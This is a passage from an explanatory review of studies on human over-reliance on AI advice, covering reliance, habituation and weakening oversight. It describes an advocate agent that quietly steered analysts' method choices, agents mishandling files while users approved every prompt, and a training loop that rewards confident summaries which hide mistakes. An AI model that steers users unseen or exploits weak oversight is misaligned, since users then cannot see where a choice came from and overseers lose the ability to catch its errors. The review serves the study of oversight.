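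The fact that participants didn't mention the agent is weaker evidence that they were unaware of its influence than it seems. People who have to defend a statistical method usually explain why it is suitable, not who suggested it. Some of the arguments they repeated are probably ones any analyst would give for that option, though the nearly verbatim passages are harder to explain this way. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. The difference hardly matters to someone reading the finished report, since neither kind of analyst tells them where the choice came from.

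*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI advisers, cites evidence that people can be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks. The analysts may not have seen their choices as subjective, because the agent presented each one as a technical matter with a good answer. This could explain why they didn't resist more. The researchers attribute the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option". It rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other.

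Experience did not reliably protect people either. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, says that education, self-rated skill and trust in AI didn't reliably protect people, though with 50 participants the trial could have missed moderate differences. Experts did better in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), which describes 20 professionals working with an agent on a data-science test. People who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, and experts more often gave up some progress to check the agent's work. The contrast makes sense if expertise mainly helps people find mistakes, because the agent's suggestions in the Greenfields analysis contained none.

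The trial was limited to one task, and its participants knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan before the analysis but after the first 17 participants had started. They also instructed the agent to act as an advocate, and an ordinary agent might argue less insistently.

The agent still had a lean when the researchers did not assign one, choosing the same five options in 91% of runs. Ten organisations that each consulted it could therefore reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. The researchers could see the agent's influence because they varied its lean by coin flip. In normal use the lean would stay the same, so nobody would have anything to compare it with.

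Working without the agent may be worse. Another 11 analysts worked without AI, and IT之家 reports serious flaws in 55% of their analyses, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without it and 65 with it. The comparison is rough because the analysts chose their own group and the percentages correspond to only about six analyses of 11 and three of 50. Still, an agent can reduce errors and also take over choices where more than one option is defensible. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should present the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first, but they did not test either idea.

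### Saying "I don't know"

An analyst who finds both options defensible can say so and recommend neither until the board explains what it wants. AI may make people less willing to hold back in this way. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, report five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Participants faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer.

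Some participants could consult Step 3.5 Flash, a fairly weak language model, and the researchers chose questions that it would nearly always get wrong. Several stronger models also failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. In the first experiment, the model answered live. In the others, participants saw answers it had given earlier. They had to ask for these answers except in the last experiment, where the answers appeared automatically.

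In some groups, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no payment for accuracy | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
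| 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers. It also lowered the total number of correct answers, so some people who would have answered correctly must have given the AI's wrong answer instead. In the second experiment, the only one that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 among people who were not paid for accuracy.

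Payment helped a little. In the third and fourth experiments, it raised the share of questions that people with AI declined by about six percentage points, but they still declined far fewer than people without AI. In the second experiment, it had no significant effect on how often they declined. Participants who stood to gain or lose money also asked for the AI's answer less often and were right more often. This agrees with the maze experiments, in which people over-relied less when a correct answer was worth more.

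People with AI doubted their answers less, and this also lost them money. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, answering earns 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) cents on average, which is positive only when *p* is above one half. In the third experiment, people without AI lost about half a cent per question. People with AI were right on 16% of the questions and wrong on 76%, so they lost about 6 cents per question, when leaving all six questions blank would have lost them nothing.

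Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had to judge the tool by what they knew, and someone whose chatbot usually gets film trivia right has some reason to think its answer is more likely right than wrong. The experiments show that people accept an answer where they would otherwise have admitted ignorance, but not that they ignored good grounds for doubt. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect is as large when the AI is usually right. Much of the drop would be desirable when the AI is usually right.

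The film questions, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo*, were difficult rather than ambiguous, because anyone with the film could check the answer. A person who answered "I don't know" lacked a fact, whereas the cooperative's analyst might have all the facts and still be right to say that they don't settle the question. A fluent answer seems likely to discourage both kinds of restraint, and the Greenfields analysts seldom asked what could be said for the other option, but the film experiments did not test this. Suspending judgement on an ambiguous question also takes more work than leaving a box empty, because the person has to explain what the answer depends on.

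### Why questions might help more

The simplest explanation for Pokorny's result is that ambiguous cases leave more room to improve. In a made-up example, people without help get 90% of clear cases and 60% of ambiguous cases right. A remedy that corrects half of their mistakes adds 5 percentage points in the clear cases and 20 in the ambiguous ones. It looks four times as effective in the ambiguous cases, although it corrects the same share of mistakes in both. If this explanation is right, ambiguity itself makes no difference, and questions should help just as much with cases that are equally hard but have a checkable answer.

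The other explanation is that conclusions depend more on assumptions when the evidence is ambiguous. If the advice service raised yield per hectare by 6% but yield per unit of cost by only 1%, the recommendation could depend on which of these the AI took "productivity" to mean, and an analyst who asked would uncover the deciding assumption. If both figures were 8%, the same question would uncover the same assumption, but the service would pass the board's test under either definition. Adversarial questions often concern assumptions, so they should help most when an assumption decides the answer.

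The Greenfields trial gives this some indirect support. The agent influenced participants through assumptions that they often accepted without asking about alternatives. A required question would at least have made them notice that they were choosing. They might still have made the same choices, since even participants who already had a preference often dropped it.

### Why they might help less

The logistics officer's questions were useful because a phone call to a haulage firm could answer them, but no such check can settle whether a cooperative should care more about land or money. If people check advice only when they are likely to learn something, they have less reason to check it when no answer would show it to be wrong.

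Both options are also easy to object to. Yield per hectare ignores what the farmers spent, and yield per unit of cost penalises those who have just invested in better equipment. A critic told to attack the analyst's choice will have a reasonable objection whichever she makes, so she can't judge which option is better from the existence of an objection. If the software objects only to the AI's recommendation, it could even reproduce the original problem in reverse, because the coin flip would determine which option she learns to distrust. To avoid this, the software's questions would have to challenge both options equally.

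Disagreement can make people more cautious without making them more accurate. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants who received advice from several AIs followed the majority less when the AIs disagreed, but this did not necessarily improve their decisions. Those decisions had right answers, so improvement was possible. When a question has no right answer, an analyst who hears an objection that can't be resolved may only become less confident, which helps if she was overconfident but otherwise does harm.

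Alternative scenarios have a similar problem. Four decisions with two options each allow 16 analyses, and ten such decisions allow 1,024. An AI can run them all, but if no evidence favours one over another, the analyst still can't tell which to choose. A long list may even strengthen her first belief, as happened when people had to think of ten alternatives. The spread of the results is more useful. If 15 of the 16 analyses put the benefit above the board's threshold, the choice of method hardly matters. If only eight do, she can report that the answer depends on the method and ask the board which question it meant.

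Researchers have tested parts of these arguments, but mostly on questions with right answers. Pokorny varied ambiguity, but room to improve and the importance of assumptions both increase with ambiguity, so his comparison can't separate them. That would require clear cases on which people without help do as badly as they do on the ambiguous ones.

The Greenfields trial measured the agent's influence but did not test a remedy. Its design could be used to test one, because measuring the lean effect requires no right answer. Suppose half of the analysts had to name the assumption behind each suggestion and say when a competent colleague would reject it. If questioning restores their own judgement, the lean effect in that group should fall well below 72 points. If they answered the questions but still took the agent's side, it would stay at about 72.

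## Why error rates, repetition and time pressure change the result

Researchers usually test people with an AI that is wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, because only wrong advice can reveal over-reliance. The AI was wrong on 25% of the meal questions, for example, and on 30% of the later mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the mammogram figures directly to practice. An intervention that helps at these error rates may do harm when the AI is nearly always right, even if people respond to the intervention in the same way.

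### Where gains and losses cancel out

Let *e* be the AI error rate, the share of all cases in which the AI's advice is wrong. Let *g* be the gain in accuracy that an intervention produces when the AI is wrong, and *l* the loss when the AI is right, both in percentage points. Then

change in accuracy = *e* × *g* − (1 − *e*) × *l*.

The gain and the loss cancel out when *e* = *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*). If the AI is wrong less often than that, the intervention lowers accuracy.

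In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cognitive forcing raised accuracy on the choice of ingredient by 19 points when the AI was wrong and seems to have lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. With that gain and loss, forcing would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 21% of the time (5 ÷ 24). If the AI were wrong only 2% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by about 4.5 points.

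The table applies the formula to two other experiments as well.

| | Gain when the AI is wrong | Loss when the AI is right | Break-even error rate | Change in accuracy at a 2% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing, choice of ingredient | 19 | 5 | 21% | −4.5 |
| Forcing, full substitution | 6 | 4.7 | 44% | −4.5 |
| Questions about reasons, house prices | 13 at most | 8 | 38% or more | −7.6 or worse |
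| Judging first, trainee teachers | 17 | 1 | 6% | −0.6 |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Rounding alone could put the break-even rate for the ingredient between 16% and 25%. The overall difference between forcing and ordinary explanations was also not statistically significant, so forcing may have caused no loss when the AI was right. Judging first looks much safer than the other interventions, but the teachers' data are compatible with a larger loss, and a true loss of 5 points would make the break-even rate 23%.

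The gain and the loss may also change with the error rate. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked people to find a perfect letter T among similar shapes. A simulated AI drew a box around the T it had supposedly found, and its accuracy ranged from 50% to 95%. People did better overall with a more accurate AI, but they were less likely to notice its errors when it was very accurate. They also noticed a wrongly placed box much more easily than a T the AI had missed.

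The gain from an intervention could therefore be larger with an accurate AI, because people working without the intervention overlook a larger share of the AI's errors. It could also be smaller, if people who expect no errors ignore the intervention too. The loss might also shrink, since someone who trusts an accurate AI rarely rejects its advice. An organisation would have to measure both the gain and the loss at close to its own AI's error rate. This takes many cases, because an AI that is wrong 2% of the time makes only about 20 errors in 1,000 cases.

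### When one mistake is much worse than another

Counting right answers treats all mistakes as equally bad. Let *V* be the cost of a mistake that comes from accepting wrong advice, *W* the cost of one that comes from rejecting right advice, and *C* the cost of the time the intervention takes on each case. With *g* and *l* written as shares (0.19 instead of 19 points), the intervention is worthwhile if

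*e* × *g* × *V* > (1 − *e*) × *l* × *W* + *C*.

If we use the ingredient figures and ignore time, an intervention for an AI with a 2% error rate is worthwhile only when accepting wrong advice is more than about 13 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases, accepting wrong advice has to be more than about 260 times as harmful.

Some mistakes are harmful enough to justify an intervention that increases the total number of mistakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI approves prescriptions and one approval in 1,000 is wrong. A wrong approval that a pharmacist accepts does £100,000 worth of harm on average, holding back a safe prescription costs £50, and the intervention takes £5 of the pharmacist's time. The intervention makes the pharmacist hold back many more safe prescriptions, but it is worth having because it prevents an average of £19 of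 harm per prescription and costs £7.50, including the cost of those extra mistakes. If the average harm were £10,000, the benefit would be only £1.90 and the hospital should drop the intervention.

A rare catastrophe can justify a step that is useless almost every time, but only if the step helps people catch the mistake that causes it. The gain *g* is an average over all the AI's errors, but a pause may help a pharmacist notice a dose with an extra zero and not help her notice a dangerous drug interaction she has never heard of. Rejecting correct advice can also be catastrophic, as when a doctor who has learnt to be suspicious dismisses an accurate warning of cancer.

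### Rare errors are easier to miss

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the classic result by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to say there was no target (in signal detection terms, *c* rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations). Their ability to tell targets from everything else (*d′*) did not reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects,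 so the average is probably too high.

Someone checking an accurate AI is also looking for a rare target, the AI's mistake, and may become so ready to say "nothing wrong here" that an intervention that only makes people more suspicious is useful. Such an intervention seems crude when the AI is often wrong, because it doesn't help people tell good advice from bad. But if missing an error and raising a false alarm are equally bad, the readiness to say "nothing wrong" is sensible, since someone who always says it about an AI with a 2% error rate is right 98% of the time. Added suspicion is useful only where missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm.

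The effect was stronger in experiments that told participants after every case whether they had been right, presumably because this feedback taught them how rare the targets were. Radiologists may wait months to find out, so laboratory studies could exaggerate the effect. However, Matzen and colleagues still found it when they gave participants no feedback.

Adding a second or third reviewer seems an obvious safeguard, but it can fail if rarity affects all the reviewers in the same way. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each of three people independently has a chance *p* of being right,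 the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*),

which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half.

Epping and colleagues also tried a remedy on a platform where people label medical images. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. The platform mixed in images with known answers to give feedback, and for some groups the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among these feedback images to 50%. Those groups missed fewer cancerous cells but gave more false alarms.

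An organisation could do something similar by planting wrong recommendations among the AI's real ones. To raise the error rate a reviewer sees from 2% to 10%, it would need to plant about nine errors for every 100 real recommendations. Epping and colleagues did not test this on AI advice, and the organisation would have to make sure nobody acted on a planted error.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation for the misses, based on an experiment with 60 people. If mind wandering is the cause, a prompt that brings a reviewer's attention back to the case should help, at least until she gets used to it.

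### Getting used to the prompt

*Habituation* is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening. Experiments on AI advice are short, so researchers can easily miss it. The meal experiment took 15 minutes on average and had only 12 scored questions per design, while a doctor might see the same prompt 12 times in a morning.

Researchers have followed people for longer in studies of security warnings. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) asked students to install and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. The students used their own phones and an app store that they did not know the researchers had built. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell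 their browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on these rules before starting.

The analysis covers 102 students, who saw about five warnings a day. At first they rejected 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, students whose warning always looked the same rejected only 55%, while the others, whose warning kept changing its colours, symbols and animations, still rejected 76%. Students also heeded a warning more after at least a day without one.

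About a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, so the decline did not happen because such warnings were extremely rare. Experience may explain part of it, since nothing bad happened to students who ignored a warning, and some may have reasonably concluded that the apps were harmless. The same would happen with an AI that is usually right, because skipping the check would almost always do no harm.

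If habituation shrinks the gain and the loss from an intervention by the same proportion, the break-even error rate does not change, but the intervention affects decisions less and less while still taking up time. A new colour may keep a warning noticeable, but a question has to make people think as well as look. Changing the question's content would probably matter more than changing its appearance, though Vance and colleagues did not test this.

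Some evidence points to a similar decline in how people review AI work. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, examined 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The 400 reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Between their earliest and latest reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient with all code.

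Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely cause, but they did not measure the code's quality and acknowledge that it may have improved. The fall in comments adds less evidence for habituation than it seems to, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to comment on. The median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes the time a submission spent waiting, so it does not show that reviewers examined the code for longer.

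### Time pressure

People under time pressure have less opportunity to check advice and more reason to accept it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on 28 pathology experts, most of them with over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images each time.

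The AI was a working system that made its own mistakes, and on average it brought the estimates closer to the truth. To count changed decisions, the researchers used a threshold of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a common genetic test requires. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had started on the right side of the threshold followed the AI's advice to the wrong side. In another 29, the advice corrected a mistake.

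Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement equally often with and without time pressure (19 times each), but the resulting errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it. Across all the images, experts also moved further towards the AI's figure when they were short of time.

The difference in severity is tentative, because each condition had only 19 cases and Rosbach and colleagues did not test the difference statistically. With so few cases, a moderate difference in frequency could also have gone unnoticed. The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often experts who were initially right gave way when the AI was wrong. However, some experts would probably have crossed the threshold on a second estimate even without AI, because these estimates vary a good deal, and nobody repeated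 them without AI to check.

A countdown also differs from a real workload, in which a pathologist can spend longer on a difficult slide by hurrying through others. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less.

The experiment did not test any remedy, but time pressure clearly makes remedies harder to fit in. A 30-second wait on each of 100 cases adds 50 minutes. If the hospital doesn't extend the working day by that much, doctors will have less time to look at images, and the intervention may cause some of the carelessness it is supposed to prevent.

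### Overseeing agents

Most of the experiments so far involve one recommendation at a time. But an AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's files, and may ask for permission along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this makes oversight much harder. Users have to keep track of the plan, judge each action and foresee its consequences, while the agent produces text faster than they can read it.

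Many users respond to repeated prompts by approving everything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt did not make clear what the user was approving. For instance, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but the file can contain any instructions. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. A tool that learns from past approvals could therefore count clicks made out of tiredness as consent.

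The number of steps also changes the error rate. If each step has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in 50 steps is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%.

Someone who approves each step separately is looking for a rare error 50 times in a row. If she reviews all 50 steps together, she should expect to find something wrong, which makes a careful review more worthwhile. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend reviewing related actions in batches, but their reason is that the actions are easier to judge together. But one mistake among 50 steps may be hard to find, and the agent may already have done the damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 68% of 86 systems in use ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

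Mitchell and colleagues' main argument is that, over time, "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseers need knowledge of the subject, awareness of what the system is doing and a critical attitude. They keep these abilities by using them, and the more work an agent does, the fewer chances they get. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators have to take over in the hardest cases, for which automation has left them least prepared.

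They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever has a confident summary, training will produce more confident summaries, which make the next mistake harder to notice.

This is a position paper and presents no new data. Much of its evidence concerns people who used AI for other work, such as writing essays, or who reported losing attention themselves. This evidence makes the decline plausible, but to measure it, researchers would have to follow overseers for months and count the errors they catch. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions.

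If they are right, an intervention that works for a new employee may fail a few years later because she no longer knows enough to answer its questions. Some of the remedies they suggest address this directly, such as regularly doing part of the work without AI. Others, such as breaks, rotating staff and planted errors, don't depend on a tired person noticing she is tired. Making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice also gives people practice, but nobody can do it for every step of a long task.

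### Intervening only where it matters

The usual response to all these problems is to intervene only when the stakes are high or the AI's answer is doubtful. People then see fewer prompts, so they have less chance to get used to them, and the cases they check are more likely to contain AI errors. Srinivasan and Thomason, for example, showed objections only when a person's trust was high. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes another form, *selective friction*, which shows a yellow flag only when the model is uncertain.

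Suppose an AI is wrong on 200 of 10,000 cases. It flags 400 cases as doubtful, and these contain half of its errors. If the gain and loss are the same as for the choice of ingredient, the two policies compare like this:

| | Intervene on every case | Intervene on flagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with the intervention | 10,000 | 400 |
| AI error rate in those cases | 2% | 25% |
| Extra right answers when the AI is wrong | 38 | 19 |
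| Right answers lost when the AI is right | 490 | 15 |
| Overall change in right answers | −452 | +4 |

The selective policy avoids nearly all the harm, but it does nothing about the other 100 errors, which the AI made with confidence. It could make those errors more dangerous if people assume that unflagged answers are safe. Matzen and colleagues cite research on software that marks possible cancers in medical images, which found that viewers were very likely to miss a target the software had left unmarked. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also notes that information about a model's uncertainty cannot reveal every failure.

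Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested how well a model's confidence predicts which cases need a person. They used GPT-5-mini, a small and now outdated language model, and questions on science, facts, long texts and deception. The model alone got 68.9% right. Handing questions to people according to the model's confidence raised this to only 69.3%.

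Xu and colleagues blame this partly on the model's confidence, which was similar for right and wrong answers. Low confidence was still some indication of error, as the model was right only 37.7% of the time on the questions where it was least confident. But people without help did even worse on those questions, at 28.4%. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy to 38.3%, mainly because they adopted correct suggestions. They did not improve significantly when the model was wrong. The participants were not specialists, and experts in each subject would probably have contributed more.

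These figures suggest that such a check would miss roughly three-quarters of the model's errors. Only the least confident questions would trigger it. They made up about 12% of the total and, judging from the model's accuracy on them, contained about a quarter of its errors.

Better signals of doubt from AI systems would reduce the number of cases people need to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of cases from one system and 29.6% from the other, presumably because the second system was better at identifying its own mistakes.

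Choosing cases by what is at stake avoids depending on the AI's confidence. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests letting agents take low-risk actions freely, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some altogether. It also suggests making actions reversible, so that users don't have to catch every problem in advance. Being able to restore a deleted file, for example, lowers *V*, the harm from accepting a bad action. But someone has to classify the actions beforehand, and a dangerous action can look routine, as the "setup.py" request shows.

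An organisation can also check a random sample of the cases in which the AI was confident. In the invented example, a 5% sample would cover 480 of the 9,600 unflagged cases and contain about five of the 100 confident errors. That is enough for a rough estimate of how often the AI is confidently wrong, but the other 95 or so errors would still get through.

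## Whether the gains hold for trained professionals and real organisations

Suppose a hospital learns that trainee teachers copied misleading advice about half as often when they made their own judgement first, and wants the same result from its radiologists. The procedure would have to work for experienced staff, on X-rays as well as classroom scenarios, and in the sixth month as well as the first hour. It would also have to work in a department with a waiting list, where managers count how many scans each person reads. The hospital could infer little about one of these conditions from evidence on another.

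### Cadets identifying aircraft

The most direct evidence on military trainees comes from Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?* In 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. To make the groups similar, the researchers kept only people aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

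Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They could tell from the wing taper, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They then usually received a recommendation, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some participants read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, while others read that testing was still under way.

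The main comparison uses only trials with the easier aircraft and advice attributed to an AI. Cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9% of these trials, and the public in 9.0%. Both figures seem to include trials in which the AI was right. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, the estimated shares are 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, based on a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

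Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. However, most of the cadets' apparent rejections were probably trials in which they already had the right answer and kept it. The researchers describe selecting cases in which the AI contradicted the participant, but their 516 trials with cadets are about as many as one would expect if they had included every easy trial with AI advice. The advice would have been correct in about 258 of these, and the researchers count 229 as rejections. Cadets who had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice are unlikely to have disagreed with correct advice that often. The study therefore shows less over-reliance among the cadets but reveals little about under-reliance.

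The comparison also can't show that military or AI training made the difference, because the researchers did not assign anyone to receive it. The cadets were better at the task from the start, and the public identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly. The adjustment for practice scores is crude because each person practised on only five aircraft. The cadets also answered three years after the public, when AI was much more familiar, and fewer than half of those invited took part.

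Across all trials, cadets changed their answers about as rarely after advice from a human analyst (6.1%) as after advice from an AI (6.5%), while the public did so 11.1% of the time after human advice and 12.1% after AI advice. This counts against AI lessons as the explanation, because they should have made cadets more careful mainly with AI. Cadets may instead have been surer of their own judgement or more reluctant to change their minds.

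More encouragingly, cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. The description made little difference to members of the public. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible, although in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

### Doctors with AI training

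*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT and conventional references. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to receive wrong recommendations on three of the cases.

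Doctors with error-free recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors who received some recommendations with errors. The adjusted difference was 18 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 27). Only half of the second group's cases contained an error, so accuracy in those cases must have fallen by about twice as much, unless the errors also made doctors less willing to follow the good recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all.

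The trial shows that doctors can still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of training. Because every doctor had taken the course, it can't show whether the training helped, so it doesn't conflict with the West Point result. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to assign it at random and then give everyone the same wrong advice.

Some remedies seem to work on professionals. The accuracy cue and traffic light that Qazi and colleagues tested improved the diagnostic reasoning of 72 doctors who also had AI training, though the doctors were working through written cases with no patients waiting. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians, like laypeople, deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. That supports asking doctors to judge first, though doing so did not protect those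 in the heart-sound trial.

### Whether training lasts and carries over

An organisation that can't change its software may instead train its staff to look for evidence against their first answer. The training helps only if they still do this weeks later, without reminders, on problems that look nothing like the exercises.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether debiasing training improves decisions outside the training itself. In the study, 290 graduate students at a French business school played a detective game for 80 to 100 minutes. The game gave them feedback on their biases and taught them to look for evidence that would disprove a hypothesis. In an ordinary class, with no mention of the game, they also had to decide whether a racing team should compete on a cold day. One graph showed the temperatures at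 which engines had failed, and another showed the races without failures. Students had to compare the two to see that the engine was almost certain to fail.

In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 58.8% of the students who had already played the game chose to race, compared with 72.2% of those who had not. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from these shares, is about 2 to 24 percentage points. The journal abstract gives a relative reduction of 29%, but the copy of the paper on the website of the journal's society gives 19%, which matches the shares.

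Students had picked their own training sessions, so more careful students may have signed up for earlier ones. Sellier and colleagues therefore compared students who had played in the three days before the case with those who played in the three days after, since these groups should have been more alike. The gap was even larger, at 48% against 73%, which makes self-selection a less likely explanation.

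The evidence that the benefit lasted is weaker. Among the 57 students who had trained six to seven weeks earlier, 63% chose to race, which was not significantly different from the 57% among those who had trained within the previous 11 days. But the group was so small that the result is also compatible with no remaining benefit over the untrained students.

Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, searched for studies that tested people at least two weeks after an intervention or in a realistic new setting, and found 12. Most of the training games still reduced bias at the last test, up to 12 weeks later, so the evidence on retention is limited but mostly positive. The racing study was the only one they found on transfer. They suspect that its students had only learnt to look for disconfirming evidence when given a hypothesis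 to test, and had not become less biased in general. That would still help someone checking an AI's diagnosis, provided she thought of the diagnosis as a hypothesis.

Later research leads to much the same conclusion. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with students. The average effect was 0.26 standard deviations, so the typical trained student did better than about 60% of untrained ones. All the trials had an unclear or high risk of bias, and the reviewers could not say whether the improvement affects real decisions.

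More practice may produce more lasting results. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, studied 397 students, some of whom took a critical thinking course that returned to the same five rules throughout a semester, such as not inferring causes from correlations alone. The course substantially improved the use of four of the rules, and the improvement persisted on new questions 16 months later. But the students had chosen their own courses, and few hospitals could release doctors for a semester-long course.

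Professionals appear to benefit from debiasing training as much as students do. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave a 40-minute session to more than half of the people who assess national risks for one European country. The analysts' confirmation bias fell by about as much as that of master's students, although they had less of it to begin with. However, the second test came immediately after the training and there was no untrained group, so part of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test twice. None of the training in these studies concerned AI advice.

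### Who pays for the extra step

An intervention can be worthwhile for a hospital but not for the person who has to carry it out. If answering a question about the AI's advice takes one minute per scan, a radiologist who reads 60 scans a day loses an hour. If her manager judges her by the number of scans she reads, that hour counts against her every day, while the benefit goes to an occasional patient whose missed tumour she might never have learned of. She therefore has a strong incentive to type the shortest answer the software accepts.

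The trial with 44 doctors did not include the time limits of busy clinics, financial incentives that favour efficiency, or tiredness in long shifts. Its registration, which MedPath reproduces, lists all three as factors that can make automation bias worse.

Unclear accountability can add to the pressure to agree with the AI. If a hospital investigates every doctor who wrongly overrules the AI but treats following it as reasonable, agreeing is safer for a doctor's career. Adversarial questioning doesn't change that incentive. A rule that punished only people who accept wrong advice would encourage them to reject good advice.

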